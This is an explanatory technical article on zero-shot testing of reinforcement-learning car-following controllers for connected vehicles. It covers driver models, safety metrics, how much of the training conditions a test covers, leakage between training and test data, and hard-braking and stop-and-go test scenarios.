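# Zero-shot tests of learned connected-vehicle controllers on unseen traffic, and what they can show

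## Connected vehicles, learned controllers and the zero-shot test

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself at least in part and exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Its controller is the rule that turns what the vehicle observes into an action, usually an acceleration. Engineers have traditionally written that rule by hand, but researchers now also train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and shifts towards those that score well. A controller trained this way may do well in the traffic it trained on but badly elsewhere. Researchers therefore often give it a zero-shot test, running it without further training in traffic absent from its training, such as behind a vehicle that brakes hard or in a stop-and-go queue.

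The data may come from other vehicles, roadside infrastructure or a remote server, according to Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*. The most common use of the data is following the vehicle ahead. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also measures the vehicle ahead and adjusts speed to keep a distance from it, and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds data sent by other vehicles. Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024), in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, justify adding this data by citing studies in which commercial ACC systems failed to bring the hoped-for benefits to traffic.

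CAVs will drive in mixed traffic, among human drivers, for a long time. Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, noted that a vehicle fleet takes about 20 years to turn over and expected some human driving until at least 2050. Experiments often set the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are CAVs, at only a few per cent.

### What the controller observes and what it sets

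In the CACC system of Jiang and colleagues, each vehicle observes its own speed and acceleration, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference between their speeds every tenth of a second. It also receives messages from its neighbours in front and behind. Small neural networks compress each vehicle's observations together with the message that has just arrived and pass the result along the line, so a message can carry some information about vehicles several places away.

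Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, built controllers for Interstate 24 near Nashville that used a more limited connection. The vehicles did not communicate with one another. A server sent each one a target speed for its current position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. It based these targets on commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 m. The controller combined the targets with the vehicle's own speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap to it. It matters which kind of information a test supplied, because "connected" can mean anything from a fresh message about the vehicle in front to a minutes-old average for the next half-mile.

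The controllers also differ in their outputs. One Nashville controller set an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². The version that the team later tested on the road with 100 vehicles set only the target speed and gap setting of the car's factory ACC, which then chose the acceleration. This version received no measurement of the distance to the leader, only a flag for whether a vehicle was within about 80 m. In the CACC controller of Jiang and colleagues, the learned part adds a correction to the acceleration given by a standard car-following formula.

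Other rules may also override the learned controller. In the Nashville simulator, a failsafe took over from the acceleration controller and braked at 3 m/s² whenever a cautious estimate of the time to a collision fell to six seconds or less. A second rule forced the vehicle to accelerate when the gap grew beyond 120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer. A test of such a system evaluates the learned controller and its overrides together, unless the logs record which of them acted.

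### How reinforcement learning trains it

Hua and colleagues set out the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The agent is the learner, here the program that drives the CAV, and the environment is everything it interacts with. The state describes the environment at one moment, and an observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy, which is the controller, maps observations to actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network with parameters θ.

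Training proceeds in episodes. The simulator places a leader and a follower on a road, the policy picks an acceleration, the simulator moves every vehicle forward by one time step and computes the reward, and the cycle repeats until a time limit or some other stopping condition. The score for the episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After a batch of episodes the algorithm estimates how the expected score J would change with each parameter and takes a small step uphill:

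θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

Here α is the step size. Jang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular refinement that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The parameters stay fixed after training unless someone restarts it.

The algorithm optimises only the reward, so a careless reward produces odd driving. The first Nashville controller was penalised only for its own fuel use and for accelerating. In simulation it opened huge gaps, and it also crashed, because a crash ended the penalties. Adding a penalty for gaps outside an allowed range did not stop the crashes. In the third version, the team lengthened the horizon and counted the fuel used by the CAV and the 24 human-driven vehicles behind it, and the crashes stopped. A later version added a small penalty on the gap itself, because the policy had been keeping the largest gap allowed.

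The leader's behaviour comes either from a recording or from a rule. In the single-lane Nashville simulator, the vehicle at the front replayed a speed trace that an instrumented car had recorded on the interstate. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,400 vehicle-following traces from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data for the I-80 freeway in California, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. A recorded leader moves as a real vehicle once did, but the recordings contain only what happened on the days they were made. A rule-based leader can be programmed to do anything, including things no driver would do.

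### The Intelligent Driver Model

Simulated human drivers need a rule as well, and most often it is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, found it the most cited of the classic car-following models. It gives a vehicle's acceleration as

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

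where v is the vehicle's speed, s the gap to the leader from bumper to bumper, Δv the speed at which the follower is closing in, and D the gap the driver would like. The 1 stands for full acceleration on an empty road. The second term takes acceleration away as the vehicle nears its desired speed, and the third takes it away as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap and below it. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance, a distance proportional to speed, and an allowance for braking that grows with the closing speed. Six parameters remain for the researcher to choose, and the choices vary:

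| Symbol | Meaning | Jiang and colleagues, freeway | Jang and colleagues, roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 33.3 m/s | 30 m/s |
| T | desired time headway | 1.5 s | 1 s |
| s₀ | gap at a standstill | 2 m | 2 m |
| a | maximum acceleration | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | how late acceleration fades near v₀ | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a follower is driving at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed. With the freeway values, the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 m, slightly more than the actual gap, and the follower brakes gently at 0.8 m/s². With the roundabout values, the desired gap is only 22 m, and the follower accelerates at 0.3 m/s². If the leader's speed then drops to 15 m/s, the follower brakes at 6.5 m/s² with the freeway values and 3.6 m/s² with the roundabout values. Two studies can therefore both report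 that "IDM drivers" surrounded the CAV even though their simulated drivers behaved quite differently.

When the gap falls below the desired gap, the IDM's braking term takes over, so an IDM vehicle does not run into its leader as long as the required braking is physically possible. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the IDM, like any car-following model that is safe by construction, is unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. Jang and colleagues point out that collisions can still occur in a simulator because it advances in discrete steps and mixes vehicle types, so they added further safeguards to their simulated humans. The rarity of crashes among simulated human drivers therefore reflects a modelling decision and is not evidence about real drivers.

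### Time headway and time to collision

Time headway is the gap to the leader divided by the follower's speed. For the follower above it is 30 m ÷ 20 m/s = 1.5 s, regardless of the leader's speed. Some papers use "headway" for the distance itself, so it helps to check the unit. Jiang and colleagues treat values between 1 and 2.5 s as efficient. Time headway is misleading in a queue because it grows without limit as the follower comes to rest. A 4 m gap at 0.5 m/s gives a headway of 8 s, even though the gap is short.

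Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed and is defined only when the follower is faster than the leader. With a 30 m gap, the leader at 15 m/s and the follower at 20 m/s, TTC is 30 m ÷ 5 m/s = 6 s. Jiang and colleagues count how often TTC falls below 4 s and below 1.5 s, thresholds they take from earlier safety research. Their reward also penalises the policy whenever TTC is under 4 s, so the 4 s count measures something very close to what the policy was trained to optimise.

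TTC can miss the danger of following too closely. Two vehicles travelling at 30 m/s one metre apart have no TTC, because neither is gaining on the other. To account for this, the Nashville failsafe multiplied the follower's speed by 1 + 4/30 and added 1 m/s before computing the closing speed. In the earlier example, this gives a TTC of about 3.5 s instead of 6 s. A TTC threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

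### How a stop-and-go wave forms

Suppose a driver in dense traffic slows down briefly. The driver behind responds a little late, when the gap has already shrunk, and has to drop below the leader's speed to restore it. The third driver has to slow even more, and some way back a vehicle stops completely. Vehicles leave the front of the stopped patch one at a time while others join its rear, so the patch moves backwards along the road. A line of vehicles has string stability if disturbances shrink as they travel back through it.

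These waves can form without an accident or bottleneck. Jang and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 21 people drove around a circular road and the waves always appeared. The experimenters then switched one vehicle to a hand-written controller, which cut the variance of speeds by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. In simulation, researchers produce waves by setting the IDM's parameters so that it amplifies disturbances and adding random noise to the accelerations, or by imposing a very low speed limit at the end of the road.

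A CAV damps a wave mainly by keeping a larger gap, which it can use up slowly while the vehicle ahead is stopped. In one replayed Nashville trace, the leader stopped after about 300 seconds, and the learned controllers behind it kept their vehicles moving. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used a layout common in this literature, with one CAV behind a human-driven leader and a line of human drivers behind the CAV. Their learned controller reduced the CAV's speed oscillation by 54% and that of the followers by 8% to 28%. The larger gap also gives the CAV more room to brake, but damping figures measure smoothness, and a smooth controller can still respond slowly in an emergency.

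### What "zero-shot" means

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the most careful definition of a zero-shot test. They use "context" for whatever stays fixed during an episode and distinguishes one case from another. In a car-following test, that could be the leader's speed profile, the human-driver model or the road layout. The experimenter trains the policy on one set of contexts and scores it on another, with no further training on the test contexts and no data from them. They argue for studying this setting partly because reinforcement learning is often not yet safe enough to keep learning in the real world. They add that a frozen policy needs expensive verification only once, while a policy that keeps changing needs it after every update.

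Their definition covers tests whose contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, for example when a new random seed draws new starting gaps and new driver noise for a familiar scenario. It also covers tests whose contexts come from a different distribution. The difference matters a great deal when judging a vehicle controller. Jiang and colleagues first scored their CACC policy on the 30% of I-80 traces that they had held back, where the leaders were new but came from the same freeway on the same day as the training leaders. They then changed the kind of traffic by running the policy behind a leader with a stop-and-go pattern that, by their account, the recordings do not contain. From here on, "zero-shot test" refers only to a test on contexts from a different distribution. A test on fresh seeds is still worth running, since Kirk and colleagues note that learned policies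 often fail even there. Passing it shows that the policy has not merely memorised its training episodes, but gives little evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar traffic.

Writers on CAVs use "zero-shot test" for two different kinds of experiment. In the first, the policy stays in simulation and the traffic or the road changes, sometimes slightly and sometimes a great deal. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) describes a system trained with three vehicles and tested with five; 94 of 100 episodes succeeded and the other six ended in collisions. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a larger change, from an intersection to a motorway merge. A purely learned policy failed completely on the merge. A version that combined learning with model predictive control,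 which plans ahead using explicit equations of motion, still worked in most of the hardest runs.

In the second experiment, a policy trained in simulation drives physical vehicles without retraining. Jang and colleagues call this "zero-shot policy transfer" in their 2018 paper, in which they moved a roundabout policy to a 1:25 scale model city, and *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019) uses the term the same way. They distinguish two problems: the real vehicles may respond differently from the simulated ones (model mismatch), and the sensors may deliver observations that never occurred in simulation (domain mismatch).

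Kirk and colleagues treat the move to physical vehicles as one more change of context. This is formally correct, but testing a controller on new traffic in simulation and testing it on physical vehicles measure different things, and passing one test does not show that it would pass the other. In a simulator, the experimenter can change only the lead vehicle and hold everything else fixed, though any errors in the simulated physics affect the result. On physical vehicles, delay, friction and sensing all change together, while the traffic may be exactly what the policy trained on. The scaled city, for example, used the same roundabout that the simulation had modelled.

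In a typical case of the first kind, a team trains a following controller behind recorded freeway leaders, freezes it, and runs it in simulation behind a leader that brakes hard and then behind one that creeps and stops. There is no crash in either unseen scenario. This could mean that the policy has learned to brake in time. It could also mean that a failsafe did the braking for a mediocre policy, that the learned correction was too small to spoil the IDM underneath it, or that the leader never braked hard enough to test the controller. Two scenarios also cover very few of the ways a leader can move.

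## Recording what training covered and what the test changes

A run without a crash is evidence about unfamiliar traffic only if the traffic was unfamiliar, and labeling a scenario "unseen" does not establish that. A newly recorded speed trace of a leader may contain nothing that training lacked. A test can also use an ordinary freeway leader but involve slower brakes than any training episode did. Testers therefore need to write down beforehand what training contained and what the test changes.

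### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues offer a formal framework for such a record, the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a probability for each next state and a distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a set of contexts C and a probability p(c) for each context c. The context can affect the starting state, how one state leads to the next, the reward and what the policy observes, but not the set of available actions. *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) uses the same construction for vehicles that adjust their speed near intersections to cut emissions, with speed limits and lane lengths as context.

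When a test replays a recorded leader, the context includes the leader's whole speed trace. If the leader reacts to other traffic, its trace differs from run to run, so the context includes the rule that controls the leader rather than the trace.

The experimenter chooses a training subset C_train and a test subset C_test, and rescales the probabilities within each so that they add up to 1. Let J(π, C) be the expected score of policy π averaged over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap is

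GenGap(π) = J(π, C_train) − J(π, C_test)

A large positive gap means that the policy scores much worse on the test contexts than on the training contexts. For an error, where lower is better, the gap is the test error minus the training error.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Physics Enhanced Residual Policy Learning (PERPL) for safety cruising in mixed traffic*, trained a policy to keep a 2 s headway behind 100 lead vehicles from the NGSIM recordings, all with accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s². Its root-mean-square headway error was 0.169 s on those traces and 0.172 s on 100 other traces within the same limits. The team then altered a further 100 traces to include acceleration and braking beyond 3 m/s², and the error rose to 2.429 s. The difference between training and test error is therefore 0.003 s or 2.26 s, depending on the test set.

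Part of the 2.26 s arises because the altered traces are harder for any controller, not because learning failed. A simple linear controller, with only two parameters calibrated on the training set, went from 0.326 s to 1.726 s, a gap of 1.4 s. Without this comparison, a reader could not tell how much of the 2.26 s came from a brittle policy rather than a harder test.

A small gap can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. Likewise, a vehicle that never pulls away would have no gap in its rate of hitting the vehicle ahead. Rewards may also not be comparable between the training and test sets. If the reward includes distance travelled, it will fall in a queue however well the vehicle drives. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies mainly by their performance in specific test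 settings, with the gap as a supplement. That seems right for vehicles, because a crash rate in a named scenario is easier to interpret than a difference between two averages.

### What can change around a connected vehicle

At least eight things can differ between the training and testing of a CAV controller:

| What changes | What to record from training | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speed profile | source of the traces, speeds, accelerations, length of episodes | harder braking |
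| Human-driver model | formula, parameters, noise | IDM drivers with a shorter desired headway |
| Density | vehicles per kilometre, or vehicles entering per hour | free flow to congestion |
| Penetration rate | share of CAVs and their positions | 100% to 25% |
| Number of vehicles | length of the line, number under control | three CAVs to five |
| Communication | senders, content, delay, losses | messages arriving 0.5 s later |
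| Road | lanes, speed limits, signal timing, layout | intersection to motorway merge |
| Vehicle dynamics | mass, brake delay, tyre grip | simulated car to physical car |

Some studies can vary these factors separately. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an eco-driving benchmark that varies traffic inflow, penetration rate and green phase length. In others, several factors have to change together. *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (2022) describes a policy trained in traffic made up entirely of CAVs and tested among human drivers, simulated with one of three versions of the IDM. Lowering the penetration rate inevitably introduced human-driven vehicles, which the policy had not encountered in training. Comparing the three driver models at the same penetration rate helps to separate the effect of driver behaviour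 from that of penetration rate.

The record should also list what stayed the same. Long and colleagues used a communication delay of 0.3 s and an actuator delay of 0.2 s throughout, so their tests on harder traces don't show how the controller would handle longer delays.

The simulator has to save these values, which it may not do by default. Kirk and colleagues point out that when a program generates each scenario from a random seed alone, researchers cannot measure generalisation along any single factor without first working out what each seed produced. It is much easier to log the speeds, gaps and driver parameters as the simulator draws them.

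### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

After recording the training ranges, an evaluator can place each test context relative to them. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and varies gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because it lies within what training covered. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that training covered only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

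This works for factors that have an order, such as speed or penetration rate. Driver formulas have no order, so none lies between two others, and a formula absent from training is outside the training set however similar it looks. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along ordered factors to be easiest and extrapolation along unordered ones to be hardest, and a test becomes harder as more factors take values outside their training ranges. They see no reason to expect standard methods to produce correct behaviour at entirely unseen values.

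In this invented example, a policy has trained behind lead vehicles that drive at 15 to 30 m/s and accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s². It keeps a gap of about 2 m plus the distance its vehicle travels in 1.5 s, or about 24.5 to 47 m at those speeds.

| Invented test | Leader's speed | Leader's acceleration | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh trace | 18 to 27 m/s | within 1.5 m/s² | interpolation |
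| Braking to a lower speed | 25 down to 15 m/s | −6 m/s² | extrapolation in acceleration |
| Braking to a standstill | 25 down to 0 m/s | −6 m/s² | extrapolation in acceleration and speed |
| Queue | 0 to 5 m/s | within 1 m/s² | extrapolation in speed |

If the fresh trace comes from the same source as the training traces, running it only checks for memorisation. A paper could describe both braking tests as "a leader braking at 6 m/s²", but they place very different demands on the follower. Suppose both vehicles start at 25 m/s with a gap of 39.5 m. If the leader brakes only to 15 m/s, a follower that immediately brakes at 2 m/s² closes the gap by about 17 m, leaving 23 m. It never has to brake harder than the leaders did in training. If the leader brakes to a standstill, it stops in about 52 m, which leaves the follower just under 92 m to stop. That requires braking at 3.4 m/s² or more,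 even with no delay, and the policy may never have needed to brake that hard before.

In the queue, the leader's accelerations and the differences in speed are similar to those in training, but the speeds and gaps are not. At 3 m/s, the policy's usual rule would give a gap of 6.5 m, about a quarter of the shortest in training. The follower's starting speed also matters, because a follower that slows from 20 m/s to join the queue must pass through speeds of 5 to 15 m/s, which are also absent from training, while one that starts inside the queue does not.

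A new combination of familiar values is easy to overlook. Suppose the leaders in training braked at 2 m/s² only above 25 m/s and held a nearly constant speed below 18 m/s. A leader that brakes at 2 m/s² from 17 m/s is then within the training ranges for both speed and braking, but no leader in training braked like that at such a low speed.

### New traces, familiar states

A new context does not always bring new states. If a policy receives only the gap, its own speed, the relative speed and the leader's acceleration, a speed trace affects it only through those four numbers. The fresh trace above may therefore repeat states from training in a different order. Conversely, training behind a leader at constant speed can still cover many gaps and closing speeds if the follower starts some episodes too close, too far back or too fast.

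A test can also include a familiar state followed by a transition that never occurred in training. Just before the leader brakes, both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s with zero acceleration and a gap of 39.5 m. In the invented training set, the leader's speed one second after this state was always between 23 and 27 m/s, but in the braking test it is 19 m/s. The policy receives the same inputs at the starting moment in both cases, so it takes the same action. If it has been keeping too short a gap, it can no longer correct that in time.

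The same thing happens when the vehicle changes. On a wet road, or with brakes that respond half a second later, the same state and the same command lead to a different next state. A policy without memory may be unable to detect this until the gap has shrunk.

Communication can reveal some of the hidden context. For example, a braking message sent before the leader has slowed gives the follower information that its own sensors cannot yet provide. How well the policy uses this information depends on whether training included such messages.

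### A coverage check

A simple check shows how far the test took the follower outside familiar conditions:

1. Run the frozen policy again on the training contexts, and log the gap, the follower's speed, the relative speed and the leader's acceleration at every time step.
2. For each variable, find the range that holds the middle 99% of the logged values.
3. Log the same variables during the test.
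4. Report the share of test time steps outside each range, the most extreme value, and when each run first left a range.

The training log is a poor substitute for the rerun. Early policies crash and wander, so the log contains states that the finished policy no longer visits and may handle badly. Using the 99% range keeps one odd time step from widening the recorded range, but it also excludes rare events that did occur, so it helps to report the number of training steps near each end. The check also has to be repeated for each controller, since a policy that keeps longer gaps will reach different states behind the same leader.

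The share of time spent outside the training range can be misleading on its own. In the invented queue, the follower is outside the speed range for the entire run. In the test where the leader brakes to 15 m/s, the unfamiliar acceleration lasts only 1.7 s, less than 3% of a one-minute run, even though it is what the test is meant to examine.

Recording a separate range for each of the four variables also reveals little about which combinations of values occurred in training. A speed of 28 m/s, a gap of 26 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s may each be common in training without ever having occurred together. Plotting the variables in pairs reveals some of these missing combinations. Checking all four variables together is harder, because ten bins per variable make 10,000 cells, and even a long log will leave most of them empty.

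The check also treats each time step separately, so a leader that brakes three times in succession can pass it even if every training leader braked only once. This matters most for policies with memory and for vehicles that respond with a delay. None of the four variables shows whether a message was late, lost or sent by a vehicle several places ahead. For a connected controller, the log should therefore also include the age and content of each message.

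In one failure that Long and colleagues describe, the leader in an altered trace braked at 2.7 m/s², within the training range of 3 m/s². The learned policy braked at only about 1.7 m/s², and the follower later came too close. A check on the leader's acceleration alone would not have flagged that moment. The cause may have been how long the braking lasted, the speed at which it happened or the state that the follower had already reached.

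### What a reader can reconstruct from a paper

Few readers have access to training logs, but printed ranges can go a long way. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, trained a controller that steers and accelerates to follow a planned path while avoiding one parked and one moving vehicle. ("Epigraph form" is a way of rewriting an optimisation problem that has safety constraints.) They list the ranges from which the simulator drew its training scenarios, and the speeds in their six tests. All values here are in km/h:

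| Quantity | Training: lane change and overtaking | Four tests | Training: intersection | Two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled vehicle's initial speed | 60–90 | 80 | 60–90 | 60 |
| Planned speed | 60–90 | 70 | 60–90 at the entrance, 30–40 in the turn | 70 at the entrance, 30 in the turn |
| Moving vehicle's speed | 20–120 | 50 or 90 | 20–100 | 60 |

Every test speed lies within its training range, with two at the edge, so the tests interpolate in speed, and quite densely. Training ran for 100,000 iterations with at least 128 simulated trajectories in each. If speeds were drawn evenly and independently for each trajectory, about a thousand of these trajectories had all three speeds within 1 km/h of those in the first test. Yang and colleagues describe the test scenarios as based on the three training types and do not claim that the tests extrapolate in speed.

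The vehicle-in-the-loop tests changed the vehicle by putting vehicle hardware in the control loop, and this hardware responded in ways the training model did not fully capture. The controller met its safety constraint in all six tests, with one comparative run each. These results are evidence about a new vehicle in familiar traffic. The paper gives no range for the moving vehicle's acceleration and no numerical starting positions for the tests, so a reader cannot fully compare the training and test conditions. Both training and testing assumed communication without delay or loss.

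Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) make a more explicit split in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*. Flow matching trains a generative model, which here produces a short sequence of accelerations and steering curvatures. Their planner learned by imitating rule-based drivers, but the test design also applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They cut 50 areas from a map of Parma, used 40 for training and reserved ten from separate parts of the map. With ten fixed starting conditions per area, this gave 400 "in-distribution" and 100 "out-of-distribution" test episodes. They also published the mean and standard deviation of the training speeds, 6.36 ± 3.71 m/s. The reserved highways had target speeds of up to 90 km/h (25 m/s), about five standard deviations above that mean.

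The reserved areas mix two kinds of novelty, and the results pool them. Some are highways, with new speeds and road shapes, and others are city streets of a familiar kind in an unfamiliar place. The collision rate was 3.75% in the familiar areas and 2.75% in the reserved ones, so the generalisation gap was negative. Ceresini and colleagues attribute this mainly to highways being easier, with fewer turns and close encounters, though their videos showed that the vehicle was worse at staying centred in its lane at highway speed. The 2.75% also needs an explanation before anyone relies on it, because 100 episodes can only produce a whole-number percentage.

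Separate results for highways and reserved streets, or a split along one measured variable, would have been more useful. In *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments*, Chen, Tiu and colleagues (2024) divided 20,724 recorded car-following events into three sets by the follower's mean speed, with boundaries at 9.86 and 12.46 m/s. The sets still have some overlap in speed, since an event with a mean of 13 m/s can include slow driving. They also trained their models on each set before scoring them on it, so the study is not a zero-shot test. For a zero-shot test, they would have to train a model on the fast set, freeze it and score it on the slow set.

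### Leakage

A split that is correct on paper can still fail through leakage, where information from the test reaches the policy. Leakage can begin with the recordings, since a random split of freeway traces may put one vehicle in the training set and the vehicle directly behind it in the test set. Both drove through the same slowdown a few seconds apart, so the test trace is close to a delayed copy of the training trace. Splitting by day or site avoids this, much as Ceresini and colleagues avoided overlap by taking their reserved areas from separate parts of the city.

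Developers can also carry information from the test into training. Suppose a policy crashes behind the leader that brakes at 6 m/s². The team raises the penalty for short gaps, retrains the policy on the original gentle leaders and repeats the test until the crashes stop. The policy has still never trained behind a hard-braking leader, but the team has fitted its reward to one. Revising a reward after watching crashes is normal development, and the Nashville team did it several times, but the scenarios that prompted the changes can no longer serve as the unseen test.

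Choosing a checkpoint has a similar effect. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, and developers often keep many and pick the best. If 20 checkpoints would each crash in 10% of test runs, and each is tested 20 times, a given checkpoint has a 12% chance of finishing without a crash (0.9²⁰). If the results were independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint finished without a crash would be above 90%. Real checkpoints resemble one another, which lowers that figure, but a team that reports only the best result will still tend to understate the crash rate. The same applies to choosing among training seeds, network sizes or failsafe thresholds.

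Milder forms are common and hard for outsiders to assess. Yang and colleagues ran their first test scenario three times during setup and debugging to show that the trajectories were repeatable. Those runs may not have influenced the controller, but they meant the team knew how it behaved in that scenario before the final comparison.

The usual protection is a third set of scenarios for development, separate from both training and test. In the invented example, the team could tune its reward and choose its checkpoint on leaders that brake at 4 m/s² and on traffic moving at 8 to 12 m/s, and run the 6 m/s² braking and the 0 to 5 m/s queue only after all design choices are final. The final set should hold many variants of each, since Kirk and colleagues warn that testing in a single context can lead to a solution that works only in that context. The test report should state how many policies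 the team ran on the final set and how often. If the team changes the controller after seeing those results, the scenarios become part of the development set, and the team needs new ones for its next claim about unseen traffic.

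## Building the hard-braking and stop-and-go scenarios

Most tests of a following controller on unseen traffic use a leader that brakes hard from speed or one that creeps and stops in a queue. Both are easy to build badly. A braking test can make a collision unavoidable or be so mild that almost any controller passes, and a "stop-and-go" test can contain very little stopping. A tester can catch most of these faults with some arithmetic before the first run.

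### Sources of the leader's speed profile

A tester can write the leader's speed profile, take it from a recording or borrow a standard drive cycle.

The simplest written profiles are steps, ramps and sine waves. A step changes the leader's acceleration instantly, say from 0 to −6 m/s². A ramp spreads the change over a set time, and a sine wave makes the speed rise and fall around an average. These shapes let the tester vary one quantity at a time. For a sine wave with speed amplitude A and period P, the peak acceleration is 2πA/P. If the leader's speed varies by 5 m/s either side of 15 m/s with a period of 20 s, its acceleration peaks at about 1.6 m/s². Halving the period doubles that peak without changing the range of speeds. These profiles are unrealistic, since no car goes from cruising to full braking in an instant and no driver follows a perfect sine wave.

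Randomly generated lead vehicles add variety to recorded ones. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, trained controllers behind a mix of recorded leaders and leaders generated by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which fluctuates randomly but keeps drifting back towards an average. They point out that recordings lack the critical situations in which a vehicle may need its maximum braking. Training on generated leaders helps with that, but a later test with leaders from the same process and settings would then cover new random seeds but not a new kind of traffic.

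The best-known recordings come from cameras above a road. Besides NGSIM, researchers often use highD, which contains drone recordings of German motorways. These cameras record a vehicle only while it crosses the filmed stretch, which is about 420 m long in highD. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s crosses it in 14 s, which leaves little time for a steady approach, braking and recovery.

Small errors in recorded positions also cause large errors in the braking rates calculated from them. At ten readings a second, a single position that is off by 10 cm produces a false acceleration of 20 m/s², because the calculation divides twice by a tenth of a second. Smoothing removes such spikes but also flattens real hard braking, so a tester who reports a leader's peak braking should report the smoothing filter too.

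I-24 MOTION, a camera system on the interstate near Nashville, covers a much longer stretch. In *CARL*, Poudel, Li and Li (2024) extracted 172,000 car-following accelerations from four hours of its data on 6.75 km of road. The values ranged from about −3 to 3 m/s², while simulated IDM drivers mostly stayed within ±0.5 m/s², partly because the IDM settings limited acceleration to 1 m/s². Even so, an ordinary IDM vehicle makes a poor leader for a hard-braking test, because it seldom brakes hard unless something ahead forces it to.

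Poudel and colleagues kept only vehicles travelling faster than 10% of the speed limit, or about 3 m/s. This filter would be a problem for a stop-and-go test because it discards creeping and stopped traffic. Anyone who builds a queue from filtered data should check that the data still include these vehicles.

Scenario names can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues called their unseen scenario stop-and-go, but its simulated vehicles averaged about 24.5 m/s, compared with 8 to 10 m/s for those behind the I-80 leaders. The scenario tested large speed changes in fast traffic, so its results are weak evidence of how a controller would perform in a queue.

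### US06 and the New York City Cycle

A drive cycle is a fixed list of speeds over time that a vehicle follows on rollers in a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes two that roughly match the hard-braking and stop-and-go scenarios. EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* describes US06 as a "high acceleration aggressive driving schedule" and the New York City Cycle as representing low-speed stop-and-go traffic.

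*Detailed Test Information*, on the US government's fuel economy website, lists a top speed of 80 mph for US06, an average of 48.4 mph and a maximum acceleration of 8.46 mph per second, or 3.8 m/s². For the New York City Cycle, the EPA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) give a length of about 1.18 miles in a city centre. NLR's *Drive Cycle Analysis Tool*, from a US national laboratory, has fuller figures for both. It also has a cycle for lorries queuing at a Californian port, which is closer to a true creeping queue. The table converts its figures to metric units:

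| | US06 | New York City Cycle | Port creep queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 9.9 min | 10.0 min | 22.2 min |
| Distance | 12.9 km | 1.9 km | 0.4 km |
| Top speed | 35.9 m/s | 12.4 m/s | 5.6 m/s |
| Average speed | 21.6 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Stops | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Time standing still | 7% | 38% | 87% |

The last row is calculated from the difference between the average speeds with and without stops. The two government sources differ slightly on US06, for which *Detailed Test Information* lists four stops.

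US06 is less suitable as a hard-braking test than its reputation suggests. Its 3.8 m/s² figure is the leader's acceleration, which opens the gap and puts the follower in no danger. The summary tables do not give the hardest braking, but a tester can find it as the largest one-second drop in the speed trace in eCFR's *Appendix I to Part 86*. The cycle was also designed for emissions testing. According to EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996), the agency added the supplemental test procedure, which includes US06, because the existing emissions test represented aggressive driving and rapid speed changes poorly.

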